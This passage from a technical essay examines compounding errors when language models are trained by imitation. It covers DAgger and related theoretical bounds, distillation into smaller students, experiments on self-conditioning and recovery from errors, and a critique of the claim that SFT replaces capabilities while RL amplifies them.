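2. The current policy performs the task, and the developer records the states it visits, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each recorded state with the action it would take there.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
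5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over at some randomly chosen steps, because a poor policy acting alone spends much of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

The guarantee for DAgger has two parts. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on the states that the policy *itself* visits. Suppose also that one wrong action, with the expert in control for the rest of the task, costs at most $u$ more than if the expert had acted throughout. Then

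$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares a series of hybrids in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the learner errs at that step, and then it adds at most $u$. Going from the pure expert to the pure learner takes $T$ such moves, so the total increase is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

We still need to show that DAgger finds a policy with a small error on the states it visits. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a problem in online learning, where a "no-regret" method is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. If some policy would have done well on the states from all the rounds, DAgger's policies do well on average, each on the states it visited. At least one of them must therefore do well on its own states. The number of rounds needed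 grows roughly as $uT$. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks, so the theorem is only a guide for language models.

The constant $u$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A racing car that drifts towards the edge of the track can usually steer back, so $u$ is small. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even the expert may be unable to save the task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 2 extra wrong steps if $u$ is 2, and 100 if $u$ is 100. The two theorems also use different error rates. DAgger's $\varepsilon$ includes errors in the unfamiliar states that follow mistakes, where the right action may be harder to learn.

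In Ross and colleagues' experiments, DAgger did much better than plain imitation. They trained a simple controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. With plain imitation, more laps by the human expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one.

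In their third test, the model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each predicted letter to help predict the next. Accuracy was 82% when the model didn't use the previous letter, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is much smaller than in the games, and Ross and colleagues point out that the model's earlier predictions affect only a small part of its input here. Earlier errors matter more for a language model, because its input includes its whole response so far.

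DAgger also assumes that the expert knows what to do in states it would never have reached itself. That is reasonable for a human driver, but less so in the language-model versions of DAgger, where a teacher model has to continue a student's muddled reasoning. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) cites recent work in which the teacher's guidance became unreliable once the student's text was unlike anything the teacher would write.

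### A lower bound that holds even with queries

The $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem applies to a policy with a given error rate, so it doesn't show whether a better way to use the same demonstrations could avoid quadratic growth. Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example doesn't show this either, because ordinary imitation solves it perfectly after a single demonstration.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, answered the question for tasks with a finite number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$. They proved that for any learner there is a task on which its expected shortfall in reward, compared with the expert, is at least of order

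$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{n}$$

after $n$ episodes. This remains true if the expert is deterministic, and even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. Plain imitation of a deterministic expert achieves the same rate, so in the worst case DAgger can't improve on it.

This rate arises because, after $n$ episodes, the learner may still meet a state it has never seen, with probability of order $|\mathcal{S}|/n$ at each step. It knows neither the expert's action there nor what any action leads to, so it has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which a wrong guess ruins all the remaining steps. The learner has $T$ chances to meet such a state and can lose up to $T$ steps when it does. Asking the expert doesn't help, because the learner fails in states that never came up while the expert was available.

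This doesn't contradict the linear bound for DAgger, because no one can recover from mistakes in the constructed task, so $u$ is of order $T$. If the learner knows in advance how each action changes the state, and the expert is deterministic, an algorithm from Rajaraman and colleagues reduces the shortfall to at most order $|\mathcal{S}|\,T^{3/2}/n$. In plain text generation the learner has this knowledge, since each token is added to the end, but an agent doesn't know what a tool will return. With one state for every possible prefix, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is too large for either formula to give a useful number for language models.

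### A bound that does not grow with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more optimistic result for ordinary imitation with the log loss, which is the SFT loss. Minimising that loss summed over all steps is the same as finding the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable. So they measured error over whole trajectories, using the squared Hellinger distance:

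$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\tau} \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

The sum runs over all possible trajectories $\tau$. The distance is 0 if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ their number, and $\hat\pi$ the one that minimises the loss on $n$ demonstrations. If $\Pi$ contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

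$$D_H^2\left(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\right) \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ is the distribution of trajectories under policy $\pi$. The length $T$ does not appear. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall in reward is at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $R$ is the largest total reward that a trajectory can earn.

Suppose an imitator is chosen from a million candidate policies using 10,000 demonstrations, and the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. With 95% confidence, the imitator's success rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000.

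A candidate policy that errs on 1% of steps, whatever state it is in, finishes only 37% of 100-step tasks. It would also disagree with 63% of 100-step demonstrations, and the chance that it agrees with ten in a row is about 0.00004. The expert's own policy is also a candidate and agrees with all ten, so training soon rejects the policy that errs, and does so faster if the demonstrations are longer. This is consistent with the arithmetic at the start because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues ask what error remains after $n$ demonstrations.

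Their proof uses the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once in a trajectory. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. A value measured on the expert's trajectories therefore also holds for the learner's. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, so the learner's shortfall is at most $R$ times this probability.

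Even with a low training loss, the theorem may guarantee little on long tasks. If training stops short of the best policy in the class, the guarantee weakens by the excess loss summed over the whole trajectory. An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens, but to 10 over 10,000, which makes the guarantee empty. A loss averaged over tokens doesn't show this growth.

The constants are also too large to be useful for large networks if we simply count policies. A billion parameters of 16 bits each have $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the bound only becomes informative at around 90 billion demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity can give tighter bounds. For linear policies, Foster and colleagues replace the count with the number of features. I read the result as a claim about how error scales with length, not as a forecast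 of error for any real model.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with tasks of 50 to 500 steps, and the imitators' shortfall was roughly constant or shrank as the tasks got longer. In the walking task, loss on held-out demonstrations also predicted reward well. The exception was the most language-like task, in which a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets by closing them in the right order. With a fixed number of demonstrations, it did worse on longer strings. Foster and colleagues think this is because longer strings require a more complex policy, and they show that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length. That explanation is reasonable, but many real tasks probably get more complex as they get longer too. In every experiment the imitator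 had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

The theorems make different assumptions about the expert, the reward and the set of policies. The table gives Foster and colleagues' upper bounds for log-loss imitation, ignoring constants and smaller terms. $C$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, or of candidates for a single step if each step has its own parameters. The last column shows how many more demonstrations it takes to keep the shortfall the same when the task doubles in length.

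| Expert | Parameters across steps | Reward | Shortfall | Demonstrations if $T$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared | Pass or fail | $C/n$ | Same number |
| Deterministic | Shared | Up to 1 per step | $TC/n$ | 2 times |
| Deterministic | Separate | Pass or fail | $TC/n$ | 2 times |
| Deterministic | Separate | Up to 1 per step | $T^2C/n$ | 4 times |
| Stochastic | Shared | Pass or fail | $\sqrt{C/n}$ | Same number |
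| Stochastic | Shared | Up to 1 per step | $T\sqrt{C/n}$ | 4 times |

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound applies when the learner has separate parameters for each step and every step earns a reward. Their learner needs a separate entry for each state at each step, so nothing it learns at step 3 helps at step 4. Sharing parameters across steps removes one factor of $T$. The other factor comes from adding up reward over every step. An agent that ruins 1% of its 100-step tasks from the start loses an average of 0.01 points per task if each task is scored 0 or 1, but 1 point per task if each step is worth a point.

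If the expert is stochastic, meaning it may act differently in the same state, halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a reward for every step, the number of demonstrations can again grow quadratically with task length. Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert can't prevent this in general.

They also prove that, with shared parameters and a deterministic expert, no interactive method improves on the $T/n$ rate for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Interaction can still help a lot in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the correct response to a wrong first action is simple. An offline imitator has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can learn only the repair.

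All these results are for discrete actions, such as tokens, and continuous control is harder. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that, for some continuous tasks, no change in the learning procedure can prevent errors from growing exponentially. Dramatic failures in robotics are therefore weak evidence about language models.

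### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Three of these conditions are fairly easy to judge when a small language model imitates a large one. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, many tasks are pass or fail, and the teacher normally samples its answers, which makes it a stochastic expert, so the slower rate applies. The assumption that the student's set of policies includes the teacher's is doubtful. A model with 2 billion parameters may have no parameter setting that reproduces the behaviour of one with a trillion. More demonstrations can't fix this problem, which theorists call misspecification.

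In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give distillation from a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where no available student may match the teacher exactly. They show that the error can then grow with sequence length $T$. Even if the best available student is within squared Hellinger distance $\epsilon^2$ of the teacher, minimising the log loss can produce a student whose squared distance is of order $\epsilon^2 T$, up to a constant limit.

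A made-up example shows how. Suppose a deterministic teacher writes 1,000-token answers, and only two students are possible:

- Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99.9% of prompts. On the others it is hopeless, and gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.1. Its average loss per token is 0.001 × ln 10, or 0.0023.
- Student B gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.998 on every prompt. Its loss per token is 0.0020.

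SFT picks Student B because its loss is lower, even though B reproduces the teacher's full answer only 14% of the time ($0.998^{1000}$), compared with 99.9% for A. If a perfect student were available, it would have zero loss and SFT would pick it, so the problem arises only under misspecification. Not every departure from the teacher's wording is an error, but many are in a long proof or a series of tool calls.

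A better training method could, in principle, find Student A. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse an estimator that compares candidate policies on whole trajectories, and its error stays within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever the length. But it requires searching over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models. They also prove that for any method built from a separate loss for each step, there is a worst case in which this error factor grows in proportion to $T$, even if the learner has access to all the teacher's probabilities. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm that uses only sampled trajectories can remove most of the dependence on length, even for a simple class of linear models.

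These are worst cases, and the one behind the per-step barrier is rather artificial, with no shared parameters and a best student whose distance from the teacher is only $2^{-T}$. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive methods can get past the barrier. No theorem shows how badly misspecified an actual student is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students often learn more from short reasoning by smaller teachers than from long reasoning. We would expect this if the students can't represent the large teacher's policy, but they might just need more data or longer training.

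A student that can't match the teacher everywhere may also learn steps it never gets to use. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to the halfway point, so practice from there is wasted. A small model might likewise finish a proof from the teacher's key lemma but never find the lemma. In the paper's method, the student practises in the environment against a reward inferred from the demonstrations, and some of the practice starts from states that a policy within the student's reach would visit. In simulated control tasks, this worked better than starting only from the teacher's states. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result by Viano and colleagues in which imitation is efficient if the student can represent how good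 each action is for the teacher, even if it can't represent the teacher's full policy.

The teacher may also be wrong. Foster and colleagues' theorem covers matching the expert, errors included, but developers usually want the behaviour the teacher would show without its errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a reply to their paper, analyses an expert whose actions are randomly corrupted. To perform about as well as the uncorrupted expert, offline imitation can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with their length. Clean demonstrations become scarce as length increases. If each step has a 10% chance of being corrupted, only about 0.5% of 50-step demonstrations and 0.003% of 100-step ones contain no error. A variant of on-policy distillation with the same noisy teacher needs a number that grows only polynomially.

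*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this result assumes that the student's policies include the clean expert and that the learner knows how the corruption works. The learner doesn't need that knowledge if the clean expert is deterministic. A small student with a much larger teacher may fail the first condition, a problem that also affects Foster and colleagues' theorem. In the experiments, standard on-policy distillation still failed when the noise was high.

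## Do language models show this gap between prediction and execution?

The theorems show that errors can build up over a long task, but not how often this happens in practice. The quantity to measure is the execution gap, the difference between how well a model predicts the next step of a correct trajectory and how well it finishes the task from its own earlier steps. Language models show such a gap on many tasks, but it can arise in different ways. Take three agents that all predict 99% of an expert's steps correctly on a 100-step task:

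- Agent A never learned one of the steps. It gets the other 99 right and never finishes the task.
- Agent B knows every step but slips 1% of the time, and it can't recover from a slip. It finishes 37% of the time.
- Agent C slips as often as B but repairs nine slips out of ten. It finishes about 90% of the time.

A, B and C can all have the same average loss on expert prefixes. A developer could find A's missing step by looking at the loss for each step separately, but no loss on expert prefixes distinguishes B from C. To tell them apart, the developer has to start each model from a prefix that already contains an error and compare its accuracy with its accuracy from a correct prefix of the same length, because long inputs can lower accuracy by themselves.

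| Failure | From a correct prefix | From a prefix containing an error |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the step | Nearly always wrong at that step | Still wrong at that step |
| Knows the step but slips | Usually right, with occasional errors | About as accurate as before |
| Can't recover after a slip | Usually right | Repeats the error, adds new ones or leaves the damage in place |

### Exposure bias before large language models

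Exposure bias is the covariate shift that teacher forcing causes in text generation. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy, scheduled sampling, which replaces the correct earlier token with the model's own prediction increasingly often as training goes on. That year, Ranzato and colleagues also proposed RL as a remedy, so that a model would learn to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them.

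*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared what language models wrote after human text with what they wrote after their own text or deliberately disturbed text. The models' own text and the disturbed text did limited damage to what followed. The damage did not seem to grow, and the models often returned to normal writing. But these were open-ended writing tasks, where many continuations are acceptable, and it is harder to recover from a wrong number in a calculation.

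*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes a more specific argument against SFT. It argues that SFT treats every example as an expert's work, so the model learns to continue as if all the preceding steps were correct, even when one of them is its own error. This is plausible, though a model also learns from pretraining text, which contains many examples of people correcting themselves.

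Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for exposure bias in a 4-billion-parameter student fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own text and after the teacher's. The KL divergence between the two grew with length, but it grew in the same way when they ran the comparison on the teacher. Two different texts should have different next words, so a growing divergence doesn't show that the student is making more errors.

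A clearer measurement of error build-up comes from a model of financial-market data, not language. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) had the model generate market messages from 4,096 real starting points and compared them with the messages that followed in the real data. The divergence was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. More pretraining on next-step prediction made no clear difference to this build-up, while the paper's adversarial method reduced it by 26%.

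### Testing execution alone

A language model may fail a long task because it has a bad plan or lacks knowledge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that supplies both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

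They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take about 69 turns.

The models had learned both operations. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, accuracy was close to perfect over long runs. When they gave the models the numbers directly, so that the models only had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. The difficulty came mainly from keeping the total while also looking up the numbers.

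Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake carried into later totals could not explain the drop by itself. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

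Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Larger models declined less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But adding errors to the history made even these models less accurate, and more errors reduced accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones.

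They suggest that self-conditioning is related to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If many of the earlier answers are wrong, another wrong answer fits the pattern. Larger models may be better at continuing such patterns, which would explain why scale doesn't help. If this explanation is right, ordinary pretraining could produce the effect without any SFT.

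The experiment can't settle this, because Sinha and colleagues didn't compare models with and without SFT, or with different kinds of demonstrations. It shows only that the failure exists in finished models. Their task also has only one correct answer per turn and no way to fix an earlier total, while many real tasks allow corrections.

They looked for similar behaviour in failed runs on three agent benchmarks, using another team's notes on what went wrong. They estimate that the failures resemble self-conditioning in 20% of cases on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are rough, since an agent that keeps repeating a bad search may not know a better one.

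### Why thinking helps

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Unlike the other models, they were trained with RL to get the right answer, and the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approach each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning rarely referred to previous answers.

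Other tests give some support to the second explanation. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a non-thinking Gemma model, although this works only if the task doesn't depend on older turns. Asking Gemma models to reason step by step, with the earlier reasoning left in the context, did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous totals didn't remove it either. With these checks, Gemma models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and Qwen3's thinking models often made mistakes in the checks.

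Written reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single answer. Without it, none of the models could reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary at once. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

A thinking model can do better because it makes fewer errors or because it recovers from them more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found both patterns. On two benchmarks that combine images and text, 32% to 45% of the thinking models' attempts contained a logical failure, compared with 53% to 55% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The two groups recovered about equally often. On tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, thinking models recovered two to three times as often, but on LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

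Longer tasks are still harder for recent models. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write programs that simulate events in a 3D world, GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were about a fifth of its scores on short sequences. Its scores fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. The benchmark doesn't show why scores fall on longer sequences, because these offer more chances for mistakes and may also contain harder steps.

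### When an error stays in the history

An uncorrected error can persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. The model had to number each record, add two figures and recognise records it had seen before. It made no numbering errors across 20 runs, or 8,000 steps in total. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

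Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, each step after Serval's change would count as correct, because the model added 1 every time. The model made no further errors, but it couldn't recover. A developer therefore needs to measure both whether each step is right given the last one and whether the overall state is right.

Serval also shows that an error rate can rise late in a task for other reasons. The rate of mistakes in recognising repeated records rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. Most of the increase came from records last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier and from new records that the model wrongly called repeats. Repeats at short distances occurred both before and after step 200, and the model missed no more of them after it.

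An agent's mistakes can change files or databases, and those changes remain even if someone removes the mistakes from the history to prevent further errors. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value partway through a task. They restored each situation, had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over, and measured how many of the next few values the model got right.

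A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both edits revealed the right answer, but the rewritten history hid that someone still had to enter it. The note also came from the user rather than the agent, so the model may have given it more weight. Still, a correct-looking history helped in Sinha and colleagues' task partly because that task involved no outside damage for the history to hide.

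### Does training on expert prefixes cause the gap?

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning a step at all. In their path-star task, several arms spread out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and has to write the path from the centre to a target node at the end of one arm. To choose the first node after the centre, it has to work out which arm leads to the target. After that, each node has only one possible successor.

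Teacher forcing supplies the correct first node, so the model can predict all the others by following connections and never has to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. With five arms, a model that has learned only the shortcut guesses the first node correctly 20% of the time. If it predicts the rest of a 100-node path perfectly, its average loss is ln 5 divided by 100, or 0.016 per token. However, the model never learned to choose the first node, and the loss at that node alone would show this.

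It's unclear how far this applies outside the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan say they haven't shown the failure in very large models and don't know whether it affects ordinary text generation. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a reply, shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing if the set-up changes, so the original failure came partly from how the task presented the graph. I take path-star as proof that teacher forcing can hide a missing skill, but weak evidence that it commonly does.

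More direct evidence comes from changing whose prefixes the student trains on. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write test programs for computer hardware and improve them over several rounds. They compared training on a teacher's revisions of its own drafts with training on the same teacher's revisions of the student's drafts, using equal numbers of examples and simulator runs. The student learned more when the teacher revised the student's drafts.

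After training on the teacher's own attempts, the student passed 45.5% of tests with its first draft and 60.2% after three revisions. A further stage that included corrections to its own drafts raised the first-draft rate by 3.2 points, to 48.7%, and the rate after three revisions by 6.8 points, to 67.0%. These results suggest that the corrections helped the student more with repairing drafts than with writing them, although the extra stage also gave it more training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of web agents in which Caccia and colleagues also identified training only on an expert's trajectories as a central cause of failure.

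Models can choose wrong actions after prefixes from expert trajectories as well as after unfamiliar ones. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for τ-bench retail, in which an agent uses tools to help simulated customers. SFT on expert trajectories gave a success rate of 21.7%. They then had the model propose actions at points along the expert's trajectories and trained it to prefer the expert's action to its own wrong one. Success rose to 41.4%, about the same as the 40.0% that GRPO achieved with complete attempts.

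During this training, the model never continued from its own wrong action. So much of the shortfall after SFT seems to have come from bad choices in situations the expert had also faced, either because the model hadn't learned some steps well enough or because it made mistakes on steps it had learned. Chen and Yuille did give the model some practice with errors by adding mistakes and their corrections to the history in some examples. They also presented the same actions in several formats, so the comparison with SFT doesn't isolate the effect of the negative examples.

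### Demonstrations with the mistakes removed

The clearest evidence that demonstrations without mistakes don't teach recovery comes from a robot experiment. *EgoRecovery* (2026) started a robot from positions in which an attempt had already gone wrong. After training on 50 successful robot demonstrations, the robot recovered 0% of the time. Adding 300 successful demonstrations by humans made no difference, but adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery raised the rate to 52.5%. A language model may be better prepared to recover, because its pretraining data includes text about many kinds of error.

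*ICPRL* (2026) tested a similar idea on interactive physics puzzles with vision-language models. It compared two training sets of equal size, one containing only solutions that worked on the first attempt and the other containing successful trajectories that typically took 5 to 10 attempts. Models trained on first-attempt solutions started well but often stopped improving after a few tries, whereas those trained on repeated attempts kept improving. The two sets came from different sources, an automatic search and stronger models, so the presence of failures was not the only difference.

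Agents can fail to recover even when the problem is obvious. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support model that, in about 5% to 7% of cases, kept calling the same tool after getting an empty result, despite a message that it had already made the call. In *KellyBench* (2026), which has models bet on football matches over a season, one model sent the same broken command about 50 times, even though it could describe the problem and was saying that it would now do it properly.

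Filtering out failed attempts can also leave too few hard tasks in the data. Zhang and colleagues note that Lan and colleagues (2025) improved the trained agent by using parts of the failed expert trajectories.

Demonstrations of recovery help somewhat. In *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model took over from a 9-billion-parameter agent's failed attempts at command-line tasks and repaired them. SFT on about 6,000 of these repairs raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, a gain of about five tasks out of 89. *ReTerm* did not include a comparison with SFT on the same number of clean demonstrations, so some of the gain may have come from general practice. Adding RL that included recovery from the agent's own failures raised the score to 34.8%. Even then, the agent recovered from at most 32% of its errors in every category except misused commands.

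### Loss and test scores as predictors

Developers often monitor validation loss, the loss on demonstrations not used in training, and stop training when it begins to rise. Validation loss was a good guide in Foster and colleagues' walking-robot task, but it can also rise while a model gets better at choosing the right token.

A model's average loss can rise even as it makes fewer errors. For example, early in training on a ten-token response, a model might give the correct token a probability of 0.9 at eight positions and 0.4 at the other two, where it prefers a wrong token. The average loss is 0.27. Later, it gives the correct token 0.99 at nine positions and 0.001 at the last. The average loss has risen to 0.70, almost all of it from the last position, but if the model always chooses its most likely token, it now makes one error instead of two. The remaining error might be a synonym of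 the correct token.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) similarly found that, in real training runs, an eventual rise in validation loss during SFT was strongly correlated with larger improvements in the RL stage that followed. In most experiments, two passes through half the examples also gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

Test scores after SFT did not reliably predict scores after RL. For Mistral models, more SFT examples raised scores both before and after RL. For Qwen3 models, they substantially raised the score after SFT but did not change the score after RL. Training only on short examples sometimes gave a higher score after SFT but a lower one after RL. A developer who plans to use RL may therefore choose the wrong SFT checkpoint by picking the one with the lowest loss or the highest score. These results concern how much a model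 gains from later RL, and not directly whether it can recover from its own errors.

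## Does SFT replace capabilities while reinforcement learning amplifies them?

The claim in this form comes from the subtitle of a short paper by Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), *Scalpel vs. Hammer: GRPO Amplifies Existing Capabilities, SFT Replaces Them*. They trained one model on the same mathematics questions with each method and compared the results. Their data support the subtitle less well than its popularity suggests.

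### The experiment behind the claim

Rajani and colleagues started from OLMo 2 7B Instruct and about 91,000 school-level questions. In the GRPO run, the model wrote its own answers and earned rewards for correct results and smaller rewards for the right format. In the SFT runs, it imitated answers by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The table gives accuracy in percent. An epoch is one pass through the data.

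| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, 1 epoch | SFT, 1 epoch | SFT, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27 | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| MMLU | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| IFEval (share of prompts fully obeyed) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

Three epochs of SFT gave the largest gain on MATH-500 and large losses on GSM8K and IFEval, which fits the claim that SFT replaces capabilities. But GRPO also lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points, a large loss for a method that supposedly only amplifies existing capabilities. SFT's IFEval score rose by 11 points between the first epoch and the third, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT steadily overwrites old skills. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the table, the scores after GRPO and after three epochs of SFT differed by one point.

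Some of these losses may be narrower than they look. OLMo 2's developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions, and Rajani and colleagues suspect that SFT disrupted behavior tuned to that benchmark. Both methods also taught the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Long reasoning can break a word limit that the answer alone would meet, so part of the IFEval loss could come from the response format.

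Rajani and colleagues also measured how much each run changed the model. With SFT, the KL divergence from the original model rose steeply in the first steps and then levelled off. With GRPO, it rose slowly and stayed much lower. In both runs, the weights that changed most were the query and key matrices, which control what each token attends to. SFT also made large changes to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. Earlier research had located factual associations there, so Rajani and colleagues guessed that SFT was overwriting facts.

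Rajani and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and GRPO at 10⁻⁶, a fiftyfold difference. On their measure, GRPO changed each weight matrix by between 0.00105 and 0.0014, and SFT by between 0.04 and 0.07. SFT's changes were roughly 40 to 50 times larger, and the learning rate alone could account for nearly all of that difference. They acknowledge this and tried to bring the learning rates closer together. When they raised GRPO's tenfold, its accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. Tighter limits on each update made the run more stable but lowered its score on every benchmark.

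To test the guess about facts, Rajani and colleagues repeated SFT with the middle feed-forward layers frozen. If those layers held the knowledge that SFT was destroying, freezing them should have protected MMLU, but the score was 57% with freezing and 58% without it. GPQA Diamond rose from 25% to 36%, above the original model, while GSM8K recovered only from 56% to 64%. Training only the query and key matrices kept GSM8K at 78% but lost the gain on MATH-500. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

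The runs also differed in length, with GRPO's answers limited to 1,500 tokens while the demonstrations ran to about 4,000. Both runs started from OLMo 2, which had already been trained with RL on checkable tasks. Rajani and colleagues describe their evidence as "preliminary", and still use the word in the abstract of their workshop poster.

The two halves of the claim need different evidence. "RL amplifies" means the model could already do whatever RL makes it do more often. "SFT replaces" can mean that training removes old skills, that it adds new ones, or both. The experiment mainly provides evidence about the loss of old skills. A seven-point rise on MATH-500 doesn't show that SFT added a skill, because the original model might have solved the same problems with a few more attempts.

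### The case that RL only amplifies

Researchers test the first half with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts adds almost nothing to the score at $k = 1$, but at $k = 256$ the model has a 92% chance of solving it.

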